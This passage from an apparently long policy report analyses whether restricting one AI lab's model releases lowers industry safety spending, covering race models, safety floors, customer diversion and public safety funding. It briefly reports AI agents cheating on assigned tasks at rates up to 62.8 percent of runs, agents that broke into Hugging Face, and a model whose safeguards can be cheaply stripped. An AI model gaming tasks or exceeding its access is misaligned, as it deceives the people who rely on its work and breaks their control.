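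Gan's model gives less encouraging results for a lab that acts alone. If one of the three labs cuts capability research to the level a common rule would set, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would achieve. If the lab instead cuts capability research to 10 percent of its compute, the chance falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three labs had the same limit.

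In Gan's model, a small slowdown by one of three labs makes the other two speed up if the prize is worth less than three times what a losing lab keeps, and slow down slightly if it is worth more. In Gan's main case, the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so rivals don't respond to a small slowdown but do slow down in response to a large one.

These results apply to a lab that does less capability research. A lab that can't sell its newest model may do just as much research as before, or more if it runs experiments on the chips that would have served customers. Rivals would then have no reason to slow down, and some might speed up to win the restricted lab's customers.

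*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. A disaster can permanently end both firms' profits, but only while the leading firm is above the level that safety knowledge can handle.

A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's does. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at α − β, and if both keep pace with safety, it grows at g × (α − β). Keeping pace is therefore at least as good for both of them when

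λ ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

where λ is the average danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate. For example, suppose profits grow 4 percent a year when both firms race and safety advances at half their top speed. The firms do better by keeping pace if racing carries a risk of at least 2 percent a year.

Both firms may still race, because each gains by getting ahead. Fudenberg and Koh prove that racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low and that keeping pace is one when the danger is high. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety progress makes it easier to keep pace.

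A review period could make this kind of restraint harder. In one version of the economic model, a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them. The longer the delay before deployment, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival notices, and the more tempting it is to race in secret. A government that holds back an AI system for 30 days lengthens that delay unless rivals learn about the system some other way. Officials could reduce the problem by telling rivals roughly how capable the system is, but that might also push them to catch up.

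Trust between firms also affects whether they stop developing. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops can't start again, and each firm worries that its rival might never stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop immediately or race forever. Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always help at those levels, because each firm may wait for the other to stop first. Very fast detection removes this problem.

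In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that greater danger does not encourage restraint. If a catastrophe hurts both players equally whoever causes it, the harm counts equally against deploying and waiting, so it does not affect the choice between them. Players may deploy even when they expect to lose from doing so. According to Tan, a more harmful catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which this happens.

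The disagreement depends on whether waiting changes what a rival does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that pauses can avert the danger because its rival sees the pause and may pause too. In Tan's model, the race is already under way and the rival will continue, so a player that waits gives up the prize without becoming any safer. Tan's remedies are to make whoever causes a catastrophe pay for it, or to make the winner share the prize. A restriction that limits the winner's earnings might work like sharing the prize if it applied to every lab, but restricting only one lab would leave the prize for its rival.

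### When a safety floor lowers safety

Frontier labs often sell their models to companies that adapt them for a particular use, such as answering patients' questions. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies what happens when a government sets a minimum level of safety for these companies but not for the lab that developed the model.

In the basic version, the general developer raises safety from zero to a level a, and the specialist then raises it to a final level b. A safer product earns more revenue, which the two companies share. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. If they split revenue equally and all the other constants are 1, their profits are

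developer: b/2 − a²

specialist: b/2 − (b − a)²

Without regulation, the developer and the specialist each add 0.25, so the final safety level is 0.5. Suppose the government requires specialists to reach 0.49, slightly below that level. The developer knows that the specialist must meet this requirement to stay in business. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist does all the safety work and the product reaches exactly 0.49. The developer loses a little revenue but saves its entire safety budget.

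| | No floor | Floor of 0.49 for specialist only | Floors of 0.5 for developer and 1 for specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety added by developer | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Final safety | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Total safety spending | 0.125 | 0.240 | 0.5 |
| Developer's profit | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.188 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

With the 0.49 floor, total safety spending nearly doubles even though the product becomes less safe. Each extra improvement in safety costs more than the last, so one company doing all the safety work spends much more than two companies sharing it.

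In this example, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to exactly the required level. A floor of 0.38 would reduce safety by almost a quarter from 0.5. A floor below 0.375 has no effect because the developer would lose too much revenue by doing nothing. A floor above 0.5 can't lower safety because it requires more than the companies would have done without it.

Safety floors for both companies can help everyone. In the table, both earn more with the higher floors than with no regulation. Each company wants the other to invest more in safety but can't rely on the other's promise to do so. The law makes both promises credible.

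Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor for specialists backfires whenever the companies share revenue and their costs have this form, and that slightly higher floors for both can raise both companies' profits. They also used a computer to solve nearly 50,000 cases of a version in which the companies choose both safety and performance, and again found that weak floors sometimes backfire.

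If a government regulates the companies that use AI models but not the labs that build them, a weak rule could lead a lab to cut its safety spending without losing sales. A release gate applies to the lab itself, so the lab can't leave all the safety work to its customers.

### Customers who pay for safety

The backfiring result depends partly on how the companies share money. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studied a similar supply chain in which one lab sells a model to several competing businesses, and found no backfiring. The lab chooses how much to invest in safety before the businesses negotiate what they will pay, so they pay it less if it leaves more of the safety work to them.

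These businesses want safer models because accidents cost them money. For example, a travel agency would suffer if its chatbot gave a customer bad legal advice. Both the agency and the lab can reduce such accidents by paying for more safety training.

While the businesses are doing some safety training of their own, the total amount of safety training is proportional to

(M × L)^(1 / (1 + z))

where M is the size of the businesses' market, L measures the cost of accidents, and z is how quickly accidents become rarer with more training. If z is 1 and a restriction halves the market, total safety training falls by 29 percent. The businesses make the whole cut, and the lab keeps its own safety investment the same. But if the lab had been doing all the safety training, a smaller market would lead it to do less. In this model, then, lower sales can reduce a lab's safety spending even if the lab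 has plenty of money, because safety earns it less.

Competition makes the businesses that use a lab's model spend more on safety than would be best for their industry's total profit, since a business with fewer accidents can take sales from its rivals. The lab may spend too little, because its safety work helps all these businesses and it can't collect the full benefit. It has more reason to invest when it has many business customers, so a restriction that limits it to a short list of approved customers could weaken that incentive.

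Tsoy compares several policies:

- A safety floor for the businesses has no effect if they already meet it. A stricter floor makes them invest more and never makes the lab invest less.
- An audit that holds the lab's model to a minimum safety level makes the lab invest more. The businesses may invest less in response, but total safety doesn't fall.
- Fines for accidents increase investment but reduce profits.
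- Subsidies increase both investment and profits but cost the government money. They should go to the businesses if the businesses are already investing, and otherwise to the lab.

If the rules are too strict, businesses may stop using AI or the lab may leave the market. Tsoy derives these results mathematically, but uses simplifying approximations and assumes the government can enforce its rules perfectly.

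The model covers ordinary accidents but not catastrophic risks, which customers have less reason to pay to prevent. If a lab lost sales, customer demand might do more to help sustain its work on ordinary accidents than its work on catastrophes.

### How lost revenue enters each model

Revenue can affect safety work by giving a lab money to spend or a reason to spend it. Almost all these models include only the second effect. They assume that labs can pay for anything worth doing, as firms can in a perfect capital market. That assumption may be close to true for Anthropic in a short restriction, given its large reserves, but not for a lab that investors have stopped funding.

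The prospect of revenue can strengthen or weaken a lab's incentive to spend on safety. In the supply-chain models, customers pay for safety, so lower sales give a lab less reason to provide it. But when labs are racing for a prize, a smaller prize gives them less reason to cut corners. A restriction on every lab could therefore lead to less work on everyday errors and a slower, safer race toward dangerous capabilities. A restriction on one lab would reduce that lab's sales but leave the prize just as large for its rivals.

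| Model | Revenue in the model | Restriction or policy, and whom it binds | Predicted change in safety spending | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | None; teams compete for a prize | Smaller advantage from winning, all teams | No spending in the model; teams take more precautions or the same | Formulas proved; percentages depend on chosen values |
| Jensen and colleagues | A prize for the winner; no limit on borrowing | Dearer compute, all labs; subsidy, one lab | No general prediction; safety achieved rises with the price if θ > α/β | Computer checks of chosen values |
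| Gan | A prize at the end; no customer revenue | Limit on research, one lab or all | None, because the model sets the safety share | Thresholds proved; months and risks depend on chosen values |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Fixed resources for each firm | Fewer resources, all firms | Prediction concerns risk: higher with few firms, lower with many | Derived from the model's assumptions |
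| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Profits grow with capability but don't pay for research | Longer delay before deployment, both firms | None, because safety advances at a fixed rate | Proved for particular profit and risk formulas |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Profits grow with capability but don't pay for research | Faster detection of stopping, both firms | None, because firms choose only when to stop | Proved under stated conditions |
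| Tan | Nearly all value goes to the winner | Liability or prize-sharing, both players | No direct prediction; players have less reason to deploy early | Derived from the model's assumptions |
| Laufer and colleagues | Safer products earn more, and companies share the revenue | Safety floor, specialist only or both companies | A weak floor for the specialist can cut the developer's spending; suitable floors for both raise total spending | Basic version proved; version with performance partly simulated |
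| Tsoy | Businesses pay more for a safer model | Smaller market or safety rules, one lab and its customers | Smaller market: lower or unchanged; safety floors: total higher or unchanged | Derived with approximations; the 29 percent fall assumes z = 1 |

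## Whether business moves to unrestricted rivals

When a government restricts one lab's model, some of the lab's customers buy from a rival instead. Diversion is the fraction of the restricted model's lost sales that goes to a particular rival. The rival may spend part of this revenue on safety work, so a restriction can lower one lab's safety spending and raise another's, and total safety spending may rise or fall.

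### Adding up safety spending across labs

The effect on the whole industry is

change in safety spending = −L × s + L × (D₁ × s₁ + D₂ × s₂ + ...)

L is the revenue the restricted lab loses, and s is its safety spending per dollar of revenue. D₁ is the diversion to the first rival, s₁ is that rival's safety spending per dollar of revenue, and so on for the other rivals.

Suppose a restricted lab loses $1 billion and normally spends 2 cents of each dollar on safety. The table compares two cases with one rival lab. All the figures are assumptions.

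| | Industry spending falls | Industry spending rises |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending the restricted lab loses | $20 million | $20 million |
| Diversion to the rival lab | 30% | 80% |
| Rival's safety spending per dollar | 1 cent | 4 cents |
| Safety spending the rival gains | $3 million | $32 million |
| Change for the industry | −$17 million | +$12 million |

Rivals gain only part of the revenue a restricted lab loses, because some customers do without the model and others run free ones. To keep total safety spending from falling, rivals therefore have to spend more on safety per dollar gained than the restricted lab did. If that lab spent 2 cents per dollar, rivals would need to spend 2.5 cents if they gained 80 percent of the lost revenue, or 6.7 cents if they gained 30 percent.

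Diversion here is measured in dollars, which can differ greatly from the amount of use that moves. If a customer moves $100 of work to a model that costs a tenth as much, the new supplier receives $10.

The formula also assumes that each lab's safety spending follows its revenue. A restricted lab with large reserves may not cut safety spending for months, and a rival that already has plenty of capital may not increase it. During a short restriction, both the cut and the increase could be close to zero.

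### Where customers went in June 2026

The most detailed data on the June suspension come from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of AI models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) calculated each AI company's share of the text that OpenRouter customers sent to models.

| Week | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | GLM (Zhipu, China) | DeepSeek (China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
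| June 2–8 | 19.1% | 3.4% | 10.5% | 0% | 28.9% |
| June 9–15 | 20.7% | 2.9% | 8.7% | 0% | 24.5% |
| June 16–22 | 17.7% | 4.3% | 7.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% |
| June 23–29 | 17.6% | 4.5% | 7.3% | 6.7% | 22.1% |

Anthropic launched and withdrew Fable 5 in the week of June 9–15. Its share then fell by 3.1 percentage points, while the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai) gained more than twice that much. *Quantitative Analysis* attributes Anthropic's loss mainly to Zhipu's new model, GLM-5.2.

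But Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on June 16, four days after the suspension began, and a cheap, capable new model would have attracted users anyway. Zhipu's gain was also smaller than the table suggests, probably about 5 points, because daily figures from the same analysis imply that an older GLM model already had almost 2 percent of traffic in early June.

Anthropic's OpenRouter traffic fell only about 5 percent, from 5.95 trillion tokens in the week Fable 5 launched to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June, because OpenRouter as a whole was growing. The later figure was still roughly a fifth higher than in the week before the launch. Most of Anthropic's OpenRouter customers seem to have stayed and used its older models.

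Zhipu earned very little from its new users. By late June its models were handling about 330 billion input tokens a day on OpenRouter. Fable 5 cost roughly $10 per million tokens, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, and GLM-5.2 cost about a tenth of that. At $1 per million, the traffic was worth about $330,000 a day, excluding charges for output tokens. Anthropic's revenue at the time was about $129 million a day. Zhipu also had customers outside OpenRouter, but even several times this amount would have replaced little of Anthropic's safety budget.

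OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. OpenAI had less than 5 percent of traffic there but received 31 percent of what businesses spent on building AI models into their own software, according to *2026* (2026), an annual report from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic.

Card payments measure spending more directly. Among customers of the financial company Slash, OpenAI received 49.9 percent of AI spending in June and Anthropic received 47.6 percent. In July, with Fable 5 back on sale, Anthropic's share rose to 67.9 percent and OpenAI's fell to 30.0 percent (Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026*). Total spending roughly doubled, so OpenAI's sales to these customers still rose by about a quarter.

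That pattern would fit a brief switch to OpenAI that ended when Fable 5 returned. But Slash's total had fallen by 39 percent from May to June, far more than losing a model that had been on sale for three days could explain. Slash warns that occasional large bills make its monthly figures volatile.

Ramp, a corporate card provider, offers a steadier measure by calculating each month the share of US businesses on its platform that pay each AI developer.

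| Share of businesses | June | July | August | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying Anthropic | 42.4% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 44.8% |
| Paying OpenAI | 39.5% | 39.7% | 39.8% | 40.6% |
| Using model-serving platforms (AI-spending businesses only) | 5.8% | 6.1% | 6.4% | – |

Anthropic's share rose by 1.4 points in June, the month of the suspension, while OpenAI's fell by 0.1 (Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*). Anthropic's share kept rising into the autumn. If many customers had left for good, that would probably have shown up by then.

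The third row is Ramp's rough proxy for the use of Chinese and other downloadable models. Businesses reach these models through model-serving platforms that also offer ordinary commercial ones, so actual use is probably lower than this share (Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*). The share was 4.5 percent in January and grew by about 0.3 points a month both before and after June, so the suspension had no visible effect on the trend.

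However, these figures count businesses, so a business that halves its spending with Anthropic still counts toward Anthropic's share. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that one percent of businesses supply 80 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from companies on Ramp. If a few of those businesses moved half their work elsewhere, the labs' revenue would change a great deal, but the figures in the table would hardly change.

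### Short outages and lasting switches

Customers can switch models easily in some kinds of work. Before the suspension, Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* described the cost of switching between Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools as minimal. That makes it easier for customers to leave during an outage, but also to come back. Slash found that among software companies and startups that spent a meaningful amount with either lab, the share paying both fell from 26.8 percent in June to 15.4 percent in July. Some of these companies may have bought from a second lab as a stopgap.

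Few customers had come to depend on Fable 5 before it became unavailable. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that the research firm Forrester judged the direct loss to be limited because businesses had only 72 hours to build the model into their systems.

Later data suggest that the estimate of $232 million in lost revenue was too high. It assumed that Fable 5 accounted for 25 percent of businesses' spending on Anthropic's models. Ramp found that in the month after the model returned, its share was 11.4 percent of spending and 6 percent of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic. At 11.4 percent, and still assuming that Anthropic kept 60 percent of the money, the loss would be about $106 million. But the July figures may understate what Fable 5 would have earned in June, because it came back with a stricter filter and a weekly usage cap.

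Those terms also turned some customers against Anthropic. On Hacker News and Reddit, anger at the government peaked on June 12 and then faded, while criticism of Anthropic grew and exceeded it by July 2. If some of these customers later left, the suspension may have been only part of the reason.

The Pentagon's move away from Anthropic is a clearer case of lasting diversion. While moving most of its AI workflows to other models, the department announced that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", Roytburg reported. The earlier dispute over military use prompted the change, and now that the department has decided not to rely on one supplier again, it is unlikely to return all its business to Anthropic. Private companies may have made the same decision in June and acted on it gradually as their contracts expired.

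OpenAI's revenue grew quickly that summer. Its annualized revenue had risen 35 percent in the quarter to date, to more than $40 billion, according to a Financial Times report quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. The report attributed the rise to the release of GPT-5.6, which went on general sale eight days after Fable 5 returned. A better product probably won most of that business, but some may have come from customers who had started looking for an alternative in June and switched in July. Anthropic's third-quarter slowdown is also hard to interpret, because both the competing product and the earlier search for alternatives could have contributed to it.

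Google doesn't seem to have gained. Its share of OpenRouter traffic fell throughout June. Menlo Ventures estimated that Google's share of business spending on models fell from 21 to 9 percent over the year, while Anthropic's rose from 40 to 55 percent.

Switches last longer when a model is part of a larger system. The delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that it could take six months to replace one of the Chinese models it uses, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A customer facing that much work won't move because of an 18-day outage. But if a restriction lasts long enough to make the move worthwhile, the lab could lose that customer for years, because moving back would take just as long.

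### Chinese open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. US officials can ask an American lab to delay a release, but they have no such influence over Chinese developers, and they can't recall a model from companies that have already downloaded it. China's open-weight models are therefore the main alternative that US release restrictions don't cover. A law could still forbid American businesses from using them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

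In November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies that had adopted these models. The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The chairmen warned that removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). They compared the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress eventually paid American carriers to remove.

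Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Each day, the models help with about 80,000 exchanges between Airbnb and its guests and hosts and summarize about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models.

The House Homeland Security Committee's report with its partner (2026) is weak evidence that deployment restrictions drive customers to Chinese models. The investigation began in April, before the government had restricted any model's release. It found that companies chose Chinese models because the models were cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American ones. If price is the main attraction, many of these customers would have moved some work to Chinese models even if Fable 5 had stayed on the market.

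IANS reported that Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, because anyone can download the models for free. When such a company replaces a paid American model with one of these models, the American lab loses revenue and no other developer gains any. That part of the diversion in the formula is therefore zero, and industry safety spending falls however careful the Chinese developer is.

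Other customers pay a Chinese developer or a company that runs its models. But Menlo Ventures estimates that open-source models account for 19 percent of business usage and only 4 percent of spending, so they bring in less than a fifth as much money per unit of usage as other models. Developers may collect more in future, since some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

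So far, businesses mostly use these models alongside American ones. According to Ramp, 93.2 percent of the businesses using model-serving platforms in June also paid Anthropic, and 85.8 percent also paid OpenAI. They spent a median of $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times the median for all businesses that buy AI. Cheap models may let these companies do more with AI without reducing what they pay the American labs.

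Customers abroad could behave differently. The June directive barred foreign users specifically, and the analyst David Linthicum warned that they might switch to models from their own countries. He thought China had such models and Europe didn't. Ramp's data cover American businesses, so they would not show foreign customers leaving.

### How far behind the open models are

A customer can replace a restricted model only if another can do the same work. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that proprietary models had already reached. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

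In September, Mozilla estimated the gap at about four months. It used different measures, including the length of tasks a model can complete, so the two estimates don't show that the gap is closing. But the remaining gap may not matter to many customers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the same coding and agentic tasks that had produced Anthropic's rapid growth.

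A delay could use up much of an American lab's lead. If open-weight developers are 93 days behind and keep their pace, a 30-day review cuts the time the lab has the better product on sale from 93 days to 63. A 90-day delay would cut that to three days, leaving the lab little time to charge a premium before a much cheaper model of similar quality arrived.

But the Chinese developers might not keep their pace if they depend on American models. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs from American models and copy their abilities. Developers can't harvest outputs from a model that is not yet on sale, so a restriction that delays an American model may also delay its imitators and leave the lab's lead closer to 93 days. How much of the lead remains depends on how much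 of China's progress comes from copying, which is hard for outsiders to measure.

The gap can also be smaller in the area that worries officials most than it is overall. In September an American lab reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees add that someone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of compute. Once attackers could download a comparable model, continuing to hold back the American one would do less to keep the capability from them, and the lab would still lose sales.

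### Restrictions on rivals

Rivals may face restrictions too. OpenAI could not take full advantage of Fable 5's absence in June because the government had also limited GPT-5.6. Customers who wanted the strongest available model had few American options, which may be one reason so many stayed with Anthropic's older models.

Chinese labs depend on American chips, often in data centers outside China. A US rule in effect since November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). If Moonshot lost this access entirely, it would expect the time between its major releases to double to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese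 AI model development* (2026). The capability gap would then probably widen, though models that companies have already downloaded would keep working.

China may also regulate its own labs more. Its economic planning agency announced on November 3 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Strict standards could slow Chinese releases or raise safety spending, but the agency has only announced a plan. China has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such limits would help American labs keep more of their customers during a US restriction.

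Some Chinese labs already give up capability for safety. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This loss is an example of the safety tax described earlier. Removing the knowledge may also be more durable than training a model to refuse, since users who have the weights can undo refusal training. But the previous Kimi model scored 33 percent on the same test, so the new one is much more useful to an attacker even after the change.

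American labs also differ widely in how their models behave. The security startup Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on assigned tasks across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
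| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Work could move from Anthropic to a worse-behaved model without leaving the United States. SpaceXAI's model cheats 12 times as often, though OpenAI's cheats less. Kharazian found that 6.3 percent of the businesses on Ramp paid SpaceXAI in October, up 2.2 points in a month.

These rates can't be used as s in the formula, because they don't measure spending. The rates for Google's two models differ almost eightfold, although the company has one overall safety budget. A model may cheat more because it is smaller or older, or because its training rewarded finishing tasks by any means. Cheating is also only one kind of bad behavior, and a lab could reduce it cheaply while neglecting work on more serious dangers.

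Determining whether industry safety spending rose or fell would require both data on where Anthropic's customers went and comparable spending figures from its rivals. If Anthropic spends about 1.8 cents per dollar of revenue on safety compute and half of its lost sales go to OpenAI, the total would rise only if OpenAI spent more than 3.6 cents per dollar of revenue.

### The dispute over release gates

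Anthropic warns in its prospectus that tighter regulation in the United States and other Western countries may let competitors in less regulated places innovate, grow and deploy their products faster (Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*). It adds that future restrictions could last longer than June's or cover more models. Much of the press coverage of GLM-5.2 similarly argued that the United States had held itself back and China had quickly taken advantage. Customers can switch quickly. Reuters cited a RAND estimate that Chinese models' share of the global market rose from 3 to 13 percent within two months of the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025.

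Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, thinks people may be overrating the growth in business use of Chinese models. Use remains low and mostly limited to companies that already spend heavily on AI, and the American labs have advantages in distribution and trust. Switching to a Chinese model can also save less than the difference in token prices, because the model may use more tokens. In one comparison, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens on a task that took GPT-5.5 16,000. The analyst Poe Zhao expected developers to send some of their work to GLM-5.2 without immediately replacing their other models.

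The evidence from June supports Kharazian for short restrictions, at least among American businesses. It is of little use for predicting the effects of a restriction of six months or a year, by which time open-weight models might match the restricted model and customers would have had time to rebuild their systems. The prospectus's warning is more convincing for these longer restrictions.

Some people who accept this danger conclude that a rule should bind every lab. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a statement that Anthropic will slow its development only if the whole industry does. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone achieves only about 27 percent of the reduction in risk, which also supports a common rule. If every American lab faced the same release gate, none could win customers from another by facing a lighter one.

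However, a rule that applies only to American labs could push more customers to Chinese models. In June, customers who lost access to Fable 5 could use older Claude models or wait for GPT-5.6. But if the government held back every new American model for a year, the best new model on the market might be Chinese, and customers who downloaded it might pay its developer nothing. The chip rule could limit this shift by slowing Chinese labs. An agreement with China on common standards could also limit it.

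Exemptions create a similar problem within the United States. Amodei wrote in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and many of the rules it has favored exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or spending (Fortune (2026)). These exemptions counter the charge that Anthropic wants regulation to protect itself from competition. But some of a restricted lab's customers would move to companies that have no duty to do the same safety work. A small company could grow quickly during a long restriction and still spend very little on safety until it reached the threshold.

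## Whether public money fills the gap

Governments and charities are paying for more safety work, but most of their money goes to government testers, universities and nonprofits, and very little goes to frontier labs. If a deployment restriction led a lab to cut its own safety work, this funding could keep some kinds of research going elsewhere, but it couldn't replace work that only the lab can do.

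### Who pays for safety work outside the labs

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the most powerful models before release. In October 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) planned to give it £60 million a year through March 2030, slightly less than the £66 million it received in 2025–26. A year later the government added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is about $161 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the institute spreads the increase evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it will have £100 million a year, or about $134 million.

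The same British package includes £60 million for cyber defenses and £70 million for a center that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. This spending could limit the damage attackers do with a dangerous model, but it doesn't make the model safer.

The US equivalent of the British institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and tested GPT-5.6 before its broad release. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's budget at $11 million and the administration's request for fiscal year 2027 at $28 million. Part of the increase would go to promoting American AI abroad. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), signed by members of Congress, gives a slightly lower current figure of $10 million, out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI work.

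Congress has considered giving the center more money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would establish the center in law and authorize funding for it. Tech Jack Solutions reported that a draft bill from the same month would authorize $100 million a year through 2029. But authorizing money only permits Congress to provide it later in a spending bill. The Senate's spending bill for 2027 would give NIST $1.1 billion in total, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

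Other public programs are also modest. Canada launched its AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. In 2025 the European Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million over three years for help assessing the risks of general-purpose models. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency started a £59 million program in 2024 on mathematical guarantees of AI safety. In the United States, the National Science Foundation and two charities announced $20 million in 2023 for research on safe machine learning.

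Britain's institute also runs the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to study how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. In February 2026 it had £27 million for about 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of that, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also contributed. The government promised a second round for that summer, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now states that applications are closed and that a similar program in 2026 is unlikely.

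Charities give amounts comparable to those of governments. Coefficient Giving, one of the main funders of AI safety research, gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, was finalizing more than $130 million in "AI resilience" grants in June 2026, according to Zaremba in *Resilience in the age of AI*. Model safety is only one of the program's four areas, along with biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

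The OpenAI Foundation expects to give away more than $1 billion within a year and eventually $25 billion, but much of this will go to medicine. For example, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for health and biology datasets. The foundation intends its model safety money for independent testing, industry standards and basic research.

The table shows the main funding sources as rough yearly amounts. The amounts for the Alignment Project and the charities' grants are probably too high, because they are calculated as if the funders gave the same sum every year.

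| Source | Millions of dollars a year | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 134 | Mostly government testers and researchers |
| Alignment Project | 36 | Outside researchers |
| UK research agency program | 20 | Outside researchers |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 11 | Government testers |
| Canadian AI safety institute | 7 | Government and outside researchers |
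| European Commission contracts | 4 | Outside contractors |
| OpenAI Foundation, all resilience grants | 130 | Outside organizations |
| Coefficient Giving, Redwood grant only | 36 | Outside researchers |
| Total | 378 | |

This total is less than a third of the $1.2 billion a year that one lab, Anthropic, might spend on safety compute alone. It omits many smaller grants, including others from Coefficient Giving, but includes a lot of funding for work on biology, cybersecurity and young people. It may count some money twice, because the institute may pay for part of the Alignment Project from its own budget.

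A restriction would remove only part of a lab's safety budget, so the loss may be much smaller than $1.2 billion. The lower estimate of the June suspension's cost is $106 million. If a lab spends 1.8 cents of each dollar of revenue on safety compute, that loss would reduce the spending by about $2 million, which a single large grant could cover. But a restriction that removed 30 percent of Anthropic's revenue for a year would cost about $20 billion in sales. At the same rate, spending on safety compute would fall by about $360 million, nearly as much as all the funding in the table.

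The labs also fund outside safety work. OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution to the Alignment Project is part of its own spending, so counting it again as outside funding would overstate the total. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised up to £200 million in free use of their models to a new British government laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. A lab short of money could cut contributions like these before its own teams. But free use would be cheaper to provide if a restriction left the lab with idle chips.

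### Charity tied to the labs' share prices

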